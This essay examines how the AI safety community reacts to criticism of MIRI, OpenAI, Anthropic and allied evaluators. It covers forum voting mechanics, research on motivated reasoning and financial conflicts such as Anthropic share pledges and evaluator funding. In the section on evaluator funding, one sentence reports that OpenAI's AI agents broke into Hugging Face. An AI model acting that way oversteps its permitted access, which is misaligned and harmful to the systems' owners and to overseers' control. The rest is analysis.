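# How the AI Safety Community Has Responded to Outside Criticism of Organizations It Helped Found

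## The community, the organizations it helped found, and where criticism is discussed

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, policy staff and forum writers who work on the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Over about 25 years, its members have founded, funded or staffed organizations ranging from small research nonprofits to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Journalists, academics, politicians and former employees have criticized those organizations. Members of the community have argued about that criticism in public, mostly on two web forums whose archives go back more than a decade, so much of the evidence of how they respond is available to read. Understanding it takes some knowledge of who founded and funded each organization and how the forums work.

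The community grew out of two movements, the rationalist community around the website LessWrong and effective altruism (EA). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote hundreds of blog posts on clear reasoning between 2006 and 2009, then opened LessWrong for the readers they had attracted. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, he did this partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI, whose dangers few then took seriously. EA tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It initially focused largely on malaria nets and deworming. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants and counts AI among its top concerns.

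David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. Many of those skeptics underestimated how far AI would advance, which gave members of the community some reason to discount outside opinion, but that habit may persist even when outsiders are right.

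The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Transformer, an online publication about AI, put Coefficient's spending on groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The article, which complains about the community's closeness, discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, is another major donor. So was Sam Bankman-Fried, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

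### How close the ties were

"Helped found" covers everything from creating an organization out of nothing to writing a check to one that already existed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the organization most closely tied to the community, which formed around MIRI more than it founded it. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it relied on donations, including some from the investor Peter Thiel. For years the community and the institute were hard to separate even formally. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, notes in the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) that Yudkowsky created the site as the institute's property, so readers who debated criticism of MIRI there were doing so on a site MIRI owned.

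Redwood Research and Epoch AI were founded when the community had more money. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, and Nate Thomas set up Redwood in 2021 to do technical safety research, with Open Philanthropy as the main funder. Jaime Sevilla and several collaborators started Epoch in 2022 to gather data on trends in AI, also with Open Philanthropy's backing. Epoch's position is a bit different because companies, reporters and officials with no attachment to AI safety use its figures, and it needs them to see it as neutral.

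The Future of Life Institute is tied to the community more through people than through EA money. The physicist Max Tegmark founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. Elon Musk gave $10 million for its first round of research grants, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin later gave far more. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture, a London company, in 2022 with money from private investors. It shared the community's worry about AI and many of the same readers, and its founders introduced the company in a LessWrong post.

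OpenAI's ties to the community are weaker, and people often overstate or understate them. Sam Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched it as a nonprofit in 2015. Worry about AI risk was among their reasons, and some safety researchers joined early, but the community's big institutional step came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also lists the grant in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member.

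Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant hinged on the partnership with OpenAI more than on anything the money itself would buy. It reasoned that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, a lab at the frontier would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. A funder close to such a lab could press for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) and for serious thought about policy, and it would be well placed to react to events that nobody could predict in detail. Because OpenAI had other sources of money, Open Philanthropy also expected not to carry too large a share of the funding. After three years, it would ask whether OpenAI looked like a positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one.

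The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication.

Objections to the grant came quickly. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously a public endorsement. This guess about motive is shaky, since OpenAI had initially approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The seat did have some value, though, as Karnofsky was one of four directors OpenAI listed when Musk left the board about a year later.

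Open Philanthropy did not found OpenAI, which was more than a year old when the grant arrived. Defenders of the grant argue that without it the lab would only have gone to investors sooner. Critics reply that money and goodwill at that stage may still have sped the lab up. The disagreement seems hard to settle from outside.

The community was involved in Anthropic from the start. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and launched the company at the beginning of 2021, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine other OpenAI employees who joined them. Tallinn led the first funding round, the $124 million that Anthropic (2021) announced in May, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in which Tallinn invested again and Anthropic also listed Bankman-Fried's FTX associates Caroline Ellison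 and Nishad Singh. Some of the other investors, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, came from outside the community. These were investments, not gifts, and they have since grown enormously in value.

So the ties differ in kind as well as in strength. MIRI's supporters had put friendship, donations and years of belief into it, but they did not stand to get rich by defending it. People close to Anthropic may have all of those ties and a financial stake as well. OpenAI's case is different because a funder had risked its reputation by backing it, and then several of the people who best connected it to the community left and started a competitor. If loyalty explains how the community reacts to criticism, its members should have defended OpenAI less warmly after that departure than before.

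### How a forum thread works

Most of the recorded reactions are on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. The two sites share much of their software. A post may be the criticism itself, a link to a news story or a reply, and readers comment underneath and vote.

The main score is karma. Under the sites' guidance, an upvote means that the reader wants to see more of this sort of thing. Karma moves posts and comments up or down the page and adds to the author's total, which gives the author's later votes more weight. On the scale that jimrandomh and others have published for LessWrong, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 9 from a user with 10,000 karma and 16 from one with 500,000.

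If eight newcomers each give a comment an ordinary upvote and one veteran with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it, the score is 8 − 9 = −1, ignoring the small credit each comment starts with. The comment looks unpopular even though eight of the nine voters liked it.

EA Forum users debated whether this is a good idea in the thread *Vote power should scale with karma*. One complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can sink a reasonable comment. Another replied that users with high karma tend to judge content well, and that most comments with negative scores deserve them. Nobody in the exchange had data. A third participant made the most telling point: early votes are only a fraction of the eventual total and may not be representative, but they can be enough to hide a comment before most readers arrive.

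Since mid-2022, comments have had a second score, for agreement, which doesn't affect the author's karma. It lets readers separate "this is worth reading" from "this is true". A comment with +40 karma and −15 agreement is one that readers valued but thought mistaken, which is about the best evidence of fair-mindedness these scores can provide. Strong votes count for more in the agreement score too, so a large score can come from a single user. Threads from before 2022, including the earliest ones about OpenAI, have only the karma score, so readers can't tell how much of it was approval and how much was agreement.

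The order of comments affects which responses to criticism people read. *New "Best" comment sorting system*, an old LessWrong post, explains that when comments are sorted by score, readers see the early ones first and give them more votes, so a good late comment stays near the bottom. The site borrowed a statistical fix from Reddit, but years later a reader of the *LessWrong FAQ* was asking for a fix to the same problem. In a thread about a critical news article, the people who comment in the first hours can therefore set what looks like the community's verdict, and a correction from someone who took two days to check the facts may have few readers.

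Post scores are also distorted. In *Forum karma overrates some posts*, Lizka and Ben, two members of the EA Forum's staff, reported that all ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. They explained that everyone has an opinion about the community and most voters upvote, so a topic that draws more voters gets a higher score. A critical post about a well-known organization can therefore outscore an excellent technical paper even if readers neither thought it was better nor agreed with it. One commenter added that, if all votes weigh the same, 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes give the same total as 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

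The EA Forum's rules, which Lizka largely wrote and the moderators keep up to date, let people post under pseudonyms and hold more than one account. They forbid users to reveal each other's identities or to vote on the same thing from several accounts. Votes are private, and even administrators do not normally know who cast them. This anonymity protects both a junior employee who wants to criticize a powerful funder and an employee of a criticized organization who quietly votes down the criticism. Readers cannot tell how often either happens.

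LessWrong moderators also review every new user's first contribution before it goes live. They hold newcomers who write about AI to an especially high standard, and judge them partly on whether they seem to understand the site's culture. Users with enough karma can delete comments under their own posts and ban particular people from replying. There are sensible reasons for these rules, since the site draws a lot of low-effort writing about AI. But a reporter who joins to defend an article needs a moderator's approval for their first comment and starts with a vote worth one point.

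### What the threads miss

A thread is good evidence of what particular people wrote on a particular date, before they knew the outcome. Readers can check those people's predictions against later events and see whether they later admitted mistakes. A thread is much weaker evidence of what the community thinks.

Sarah Cheng, then the EA Forum's interim lead, wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025) that only a small number of users post very actively, and that they probably have an outsized influence on EA as a whole. Use of the forum had also been falling since early 2023, so a quieter response to a scandal in 2024 than in 2022 may mean only that fewer people were using it.

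Much of the discussion happens elsewhere, on X and Slack and in shared houses and offices. Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, coworkers or lovers at the same office or a leading AI lab. In a network like that, people may well share their most candid criticism of allies with them in private. An outsider who reads a polite thread cannot know whether it reflects loyalty, indifference or blunt criticism already given privately. Nor can an outsider distinguish someone who read a damning article, believed it and said nothing from someone who never saw it.

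The threads are most safely used to compare responses to the same kind of accusation, either against an organization with ties to the community and one without, or against a single organization before and after its ties changed. Readers can learn little from how hostile any single thread is.

### Who criticizes, and what for

Outside critics, such as reporters, politicians and academics from other fields, do not belong to the community, while inside critics belong to it or have worked for the organization they criticize. The distinction is useful but blurry. Krueger is a university professor who also posts on LessWrong, where he has told safety researchers how they look to other academics. Karnofsky was running a charity evaluator when he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and within five years he was directing the field's largest funder. Inside critics know more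 and usually get a more patient hearing, but they have more to lose. Outside critics can write what they like, but they are more likely to get a technical detail wrong, which gives reluctant readers an excuse to stop reading.

Critics also object to different things. Some complaints are about conduct, such as breaking a promise, hiding something or treating people badly, and documents and witnesses can often settle these. Others are about competence, and claim that an organization's work is poor or misdirected. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for one branch of research into the insides of AI models "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leadership. Judging such a complaint takes expertise, and most of the experts have ties of their own. The most sweeping complaint is that an organization should not exist at all. People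 inside the community can be as harsh about this as outsiders. Yudkowsky, for example, has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

Replies often address a different kind of criticism from the one that was made. If a reporter shows that a lab misled its staff, saying that the world is safer with careful people at the frontier does not answer the charge, even if it is true. Critics can also mix the kinds together, as when someone who thinks a company should never have existed treats each minor lapse as proof.

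## How to tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

Someone who dismisses a charge against an allied organization may be protecting friends, but may also know the organization well and have good reason to doubt the charge. Readers can rarely tell from a comment thread which of these explains the dismissal. Psychologists have had much the same trouble in experiments, even though they control what people read there, and their methods for dealing with it suggest what to look for in real disputes.

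### Wanting a conclusion

Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion one wants to reach affect how one weighs evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and give it up if they can't. Their desire biases the reasoning earlier, by influencing which memories and rules of thumb come to mind. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and then reason sensibly from that biased sample. Such people feel objective because they don't notice how much of what they know they have left out.

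If this is right, a biased defense of an AI lab may contain no false statements, so fact-checking wouldn't reveal the bias. The writer may remember the reporter's old mistakes and the lab's good deeds but not think of the reporter's scoops or the lab's broken promises.

Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who had no stake in the answer and wanted to get it right. Those who were told they would have to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. A reminder to be fair posted halfway down a thread may therefore come too late for people who have already read the article.

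### Identity and arithmetic

In a well-known experiment on group identity, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults an arithmetic problem based on a small table of results from an invented study. Some participants read that the study had tested a cream for skin rashes, and others that it had tested a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same in both versions, but the researchers randomly swapped the column headings, so the data sometimes showed the cream or ban working and sometimes showed it backfiring.

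The calculation is harder than it looks, and 59% of participants in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues got it wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the difficulty with a fictional example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the data favor gun control. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

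Politics made no real difference to how people read the skin-cream table. It made a large difference with the gun table, and the largest among people who were good with numbers. In that group, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points likelier to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The researchers inferred that skilled people stopped at the hasty answer when it suited them and did the full calculation only when it didn't. They thought this made a kind of sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about guns changes nothing, whereas disagreeing with everyone one knows can cost friends and even work. (That reasoning carries over only partly to AI safety, where some of the people forming opinions about a lab also fund it or advise it, and their mistakes have consequences.)

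The result about numeracy has not held up well. If it had, it would be awkward for a community that prizes clear thinking, because practice at reasoning would only make its loyalties easier to defend. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, with 2,355 Americans and five political topics, after checking with one of the original authors that the sample would be representative enough. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerate people showed the same bias as everyone else, and they were more accurate whichever side the data favored. Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts to reproduce the original finding, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of how people revise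 political beliefs, likewise found that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to the unbiased answer.

So there is little reason to think that arguing well makes people in the AI safety community especially biased or protects them from bias.

### Outsiders and black sheep

Those experiments vary what the evidence shows, whereas the social psychologist Matthew Hornsey has varied who delivers a criticism. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002), Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson had Australians read unflattering remarks about Australians, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. The same remarks caused more offense when attributed to a foreigner. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

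Later experiments suggest that expertise doesn't help outside critics. Hornsey and Imani (2004) found that Australians were no more receptive to foreign critics who had experience of Australia than to those who had none. Their receptiveness depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive, and they were more likely to think that of fellow Australians. In *Shooting the messenger*, Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) varied the quality of the argument and found that a good argument did little to help outside critics.

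A reporter who spends months interviewing a lab's staff is roughly like the foreigner who has lived in Australia. The parallel is loose because listeners can check a claim that a company hid a contract, whereas a sweeping remark about a nation is mostly an insult that they can only resent or accept.

Groups can also judge their own members more harshly than they judge outsiders. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens (1988) asked Belgian students to rate likeable and unlikeable people, some Belgian and some North African. The students rated the likeable Belgians highest and the unlikeable Belgians lowest. The researchers named this the black sheep effect, and the usual explanation is that a badly behaved member threatens the group's reputation, so condemning that member protects it. The severity with which effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed therefore does not prove they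 were impartial, although fraud on that scale was reason enough to condemn him severely.

Given these two effects, group loyalty can explain either leniency or severity toward allies, so it can fit almost any thread. It becomes testable only when someone specifies which to expect, for example leniency while a charge is still in dispute and severity once denial is hopeless. Even then, former employees are hard to place, because readers may treat them either as trusted insiders or as black sheep.

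### Why unequal verdicts need not show bias

Much of this research has a more basic problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examined two common designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Either change alters both what people want to believe and how well the information fits what they already believe, and an unbiased person would take that fit into account.

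Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an allied lab misled its staff and a 40% chance that a rival lab did. A newspaper then publishes an equally good report about each. A report like this is three times likelier to appear if the charge is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds by three:

- For the ally, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.
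- For the rival, odds of 4 to 6 become 12 to 6, which is 67%.

The reader now thinks the ally is probably innocent and the rival probably guilty, on the same evidence and without any favoritism.

Bias would appear in the multiplier. A reader who multiplies the odds by only 1.5 because the report concerns an ally would move from 10% to 14%. But an observer who sees only the 14% can't infer bias, because a fair reader who started at about 5% would end up there too.

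More evidence makes the difference easier to see. The table shows three judgments across three reports of the same quality. The reports have to be independent, so three articles based on one leaked memo count as one report.

| Judgment | Before | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reader, about the rival | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| Fair reader, about the ally | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
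| Biased reader, about the ally | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% |

The gap between the fair reader's two judgments widens from 30 points to 42 after the first report, then narrows to 20. So a community that splits more sharply just after a scandal breaks may be behaving reasonably. But by the third report, the fair reader believes the charge against the ally, while the biased reader still doesn't.

Even a low opinion of the critic can be reasonable, because a community that starts from a mistaken belief can reason soundly and still come to distrust a good journalist. Suppose readers initially think a reporter is as likely to be careful as careless. A careful reporter would have a 60% chance of publishing the charge if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, while a careless one would have a 40% chance either way. After the charge is published, a reader who had given it a 40% chance of being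 true should think the reporter 43% likely to be careful. A reader who had given it a 10% chance should lower that figure to 27% and give the reporter's next article less weight.

The objection excuses the latest judgment, but it doesn't show that people arrived at the 10% fairly. If they got there by brushing aside earlier complaints, their present verdict is consistent with their beliefs but still a product of bias.

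### Experiments that separate the two

Stagnaro and colleagues addressed the objection by adding participants' prior beliefs to the analysis. The advantage for politically welcome answers shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This helps, but a rough measure of prior beliefs may not capture them fully.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a neater solution. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and climate change. For each, they gave the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below that figure. The message came from one of two sources, picked at random. One source was always right and the other always wrong, and participants had to judge which had sent the message. Because they had said that above and below were equally likely, the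 message gave them no clue about its source, whatever their initial beliefs.

Participants still judged messages that favored their party's view to be, on average, 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The bias appeared on eight of nine political topics, and again in a new sample a year later. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them. A 9-point bias is moderate, and would seldom lead someone to disbelieve a well-documented charge they would otherwise believe.

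Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more natural information and a different method. A fair reader should reach the same conclusion from the same facts, whatever order the facts come in. In the first of two experiments, participants learned which party backed a ballot proposal either before or after they read reasons for and against it. The order made no difference, which suggests that party loyalty did not distort how participants read the reasons.

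In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Participants had no prior attachment to their assigned side, but knowing they would have to defend it changed what they took from the same facts.

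This may be the most useful finding for reading forum threads. People who comment on a critical article have often picked a side before they finish it. An organization's staff have a side before they start reading, and their salary or shares give them a further motive. Readers who never comment may well judge more fairly, but only their votes are visible, so the threads would make the community look more partisan than it is. Critics are arguing too, and the same effect should apply to a reporter who settled on a story early.

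### Five tests

No one measured what forum users believed about OpenAI or Anthropic before each dispute, so nobody can calculate how much weight they gave the evidence. Their comments still offer clues to it, and five questions help to find them:

1. Do the replies address the claims or the critic?
2. Do allies and rivals face the same standard?
3. Do people concede specific errors?
4. Do their views change when new facts arrive?
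5. Did later facts bear out the charge?

A critic's identity matters much more when a charge rests on the critic's word than when it rests on a contract or an email that anyone can read. A reply that attacks the critic and ignores the documents is therefore a sign of motivated reasoning. So is judging an article's slant before its claims, as happened in a 2020 forum thread about an investigation of OpenAI. A critic's hostility is a poor reason to stop reading. Few people will spend weeks investigating an organization they feel neutral about, so a thorough outside critic will often have a grievance or a political aim, whether the charge is true or false.

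One way to compare standards is to look at what people say about the same type of evidence in different cases. Someone who finds three anonymous former employees persuasive about one company should not call anonymous sources worthless when the company is an ally. The final verdicts may still differ, as the table shows. A member who is anxious to look independent can also make the opposite mistake and condemn an ally on evidence that would not have been enough against a stranger. Closely matched cases are rare, because two accusations seldom have equal support and different people may have discussed them.

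Concessions are informative because, as Kunda described, wishful thinking has the most influence where the facts are ambiguous and the least where they are plain. A person who won't concede even the plain points is probably not just starting from a different prior. The concession has to name the claim that was right, which "We could have communicated better" doesn't do. This test works better on individuals than on official statements, because organizations sometimes stay silent because their lawyers advise it, and sometimes concede a small point to protect a large one. It applies equally to a critic who got a detail wrong.

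Whether people change their minds is perhaps the fairest of the five, because it allows for any starting point. Someone with a low prior can reasonably doubt one good report, but has much less reason for doubt after three. The clearest cases are those in which someone wrote down in advance what would change their mind, and it then happened. It is a worse sign when a defender produces a new reason for doubt each time the old one fails and never becomes less confident. Most people simply stop commenting, which could mean that they have changed their minds or lost interest.

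### The trouble with hindsight

Whether a single charge proves true or false is weak evidence of whether those who doubted it were biased. A fair reader who gives such charges a 25% chance should expect one in four to be true. If eight out of ten turned out to be true, the reader had clearly been discounting them too heavily.

People are also bad at remembering how uncertain things were. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the ending they had been given as more likely than others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Trying harder doesn't help much, since Kunda counts this hindsight bias among those that resist instructions and incentives to be accurate. Anyone who reads an old thread about a lab that later disgraced itself will tend to find the warning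 signs more obvious than they were at the time.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a related argument in a 2024 essay against learning too much from dramatic events. After FTX collapsed, people told the EA movement to quickly call out a deceptive chief executive, even without conclusive proof, and to insist on strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being consistently candid with it, and he was back within days. The lessons then were never to accuse a chief executive without conclusive proof, and to beware of boards that are too strong. Alexander accepted that the movement had made mistakes both times, but thought that swinging from one lesson to its opposite would only set up the next mistake. He thought a sense of how many warning signs are enough comes from looking at many cases.

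This is good advice for people who already expected some trouble. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of AI organizations are hiding serious misconduct, for an average estimate of 20%. If one organization, chosen at random, turns out to be hiding something, that estimate should rise only to 25%. Now suppose a more complacent reader was 99% sure that the true figure was 1%, and gave a 1% chance that it was 30%. The same discovery should raise that reader's estimate sixfold, from 1.3% to 7.7%. How much a scandal should change the AI safety community's views therefore depends on how much the community trusted AI organizations beforehand, and Alexander's argument is weakest where that trust was nearly complete.

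The outcome test works better for complaints about conduct than for the complaint that a company should never have existed, which no document can settle. Some true charges also stay unproven for years because the people who could confirm them have signed agreements not to criticize their former employer. When the facts do come out, they need to be compared with the reasons people gave at the time. Someone who doubted a true charge because the article making it offered no documents may have reasoned better than someone who believed it because they already disliked the lab.

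## Money, jobs and contracts that discourage criticism

People can see an ally's faults and still keep quiet about them. Someone in AI safety who criticizes Anthropic may be attacking the company whose shares will fund their field, annoying a grantmaker or future employer, or breaking a contract. This silence isn't visible in forum threads, so the evidence for it comes mostly from financial filings, grant records and the contracts themselves.

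### Anthropic's shares and the gifts that depend on them

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). When the shares closed at $87.64 on November 23, the company was worth closer to $1.6 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $380 billion in February.

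Anthropic's founders have the largest personal interest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the company's filing that each of the seven holds about 240 million shares. At the November 23 price, each founder's shares are worth roughly $21 billion. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, expected the sale to make many employees and early investors billionaires too. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the early investors. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in 2024.

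The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. A founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion, so the pledge reduces the personal financial motive but still leaves a strong one.

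Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff have joined a donation program in which the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Using TechCrunch's method, Canelakes put the fund, the staff pledges and the company's match at about $144 billion, not counting the founders, down from $156 billion four days earlier, when the share price was higher. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time its value rises by half. Charities that hope for this money therefore have much the same interest in Anthropic's share price as its shareholders do.

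Much of the money that Anthropic's founders and employees are expected to donate will go to causes other than AI safety, and hardly any has arrived. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The founders may have to wait until November. Nonprofits can worry about offending a donor before the donor has given anything, and by December 2025 EA Forum users were discussing how to prepare for Anthropic's money. But hopes for these donations cannot explain how the community treated criticism of OpenAI in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

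Even among Anthropic shareholders, financial self-interest explains less of the reluctance to criticize the company than the size of their holdings suggests. Suppose an employee with $10 million in stock posts a comment that lowers the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 0.001%. The company would lose $15 million, a remarkably large effect for a forum comment, but the employee would lose only $100. The shares matter far more to someone deciding whether to hold back a new model. If that decision cut the share price by 10%, the same employee would lose $1 million and a founder about $2 billion. So when ordinary shareholders soften their criticism of Anthropic in a thread, they are probably not directly protecting their net worth. Pride in the company or a wish to stay on good terms with colleagues seems more likely.

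### Who pays the groups that evaluate Anthropic

Critics also object that the groups meant to check on Anthropic depend on its friends for money. The figure of $336 million used in this argument comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. It is the total of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants to all recipients since 2017, not just to Anthropic's evaluators. The article estimates that this was 30 to 40 percent of all the funding it could track.

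Further down, the same article wrongly gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. It also puts the founders' pledge, then worth an estimated $37.8 billion, at about seven times that amount, when it was more than 110 times as large.

The number matches an earlier count by Stephen McAleese, a LessWrong writer, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025). McAleese went through Open Philanthropy's grants database and found about $336 million for AI safety out of $2.8 billion for all causes. The grants he lists for 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, $2.6 million for research into how AI models work internally and $245,000 for a training program. Open Philanthropy also paid for people to change careers. Much of the $336 million therefore had nothing to do with evaluating Anthropic. The count also stops before 2025.

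The accusation fits some evaluators better than others, and it fits METR, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, least. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned donations down. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR then deliberately looked for other donors. A forum post on where to give, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, also noted that METR had not recently received money from Open Philanthropy. But METR needs the companies' permission to test their models, and they can refuse it after a harsh report.

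SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, has closer ties to Anthropic. Its main funder is Tallinn, who also observes Anthropic's board meetings, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. Yet SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranks first among the 12 companies SaferAI rates. The cuts are decent evidence against outright favoritism, but they don't show what score a rater without those ties would have given.

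Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood's reported revenue had fallen from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, so its income in a given year can depend on a few large grants. That makes Redwood dependent on Coefficient, which could bias its judgment of Anthropic only if Coefficient favors Anthropic.

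There is some reason to suspect that Coefficient's ties to Anthropic might influence its grants. Moskovitz, its main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but it fairly objected that Coefficient had no safeguards to prevent such influence.

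Donations from Anthropic's staff may become the harder problem. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from staff at the leading labs, and that Epoch AI accepts money from the labs themselves.

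*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum essay from March 2026, argues that Anthropic employees' separate donations will tend to favor groups whose conclusions the company can accept, even if nobody intends this. The essay attributes this to the workplace, social circle and financial interest that employees share. "Moloch" is a nickname, popular among rationalists, for bad outcomes that everyone's incentives produce and nobody wants. The essay considers the objection that thousands of employees disagree with each other and that drug company staff often donate to critics of drug companies. It responds that the donors need to agree only enough to skew the total, and calls this a testable prediction. Nobody has been able to test it because most of the money has not yet been donated.

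### Whether shares bias the people who own them

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, has discussed his own conflict of interest in unusual detail. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published in November, explains why he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. It lists the ways the job could distort his views, including through money. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to see Anthropic's shares fall, but accepted that some risk of distortion would remain.

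One commenter thought this wasn't enough, and argued that anyone whose evaluation of Claude might show that further training was unsafe should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and added that it went beyond bias, because an employee who saw the truth clearly could still prefer the option that paid better. He still decided to take the shares for the time being, because they might fund large donations and because he cared about security, his family and the freedom to choose his next job.

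He also doubted that safety staff in general should refuse shares. Shares make up a large part of pay at these companies. If only safety staff gave them up, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making the models more powerful, and some good researchers would take the better-paid jobs. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, but an employee can't arrange that alone.

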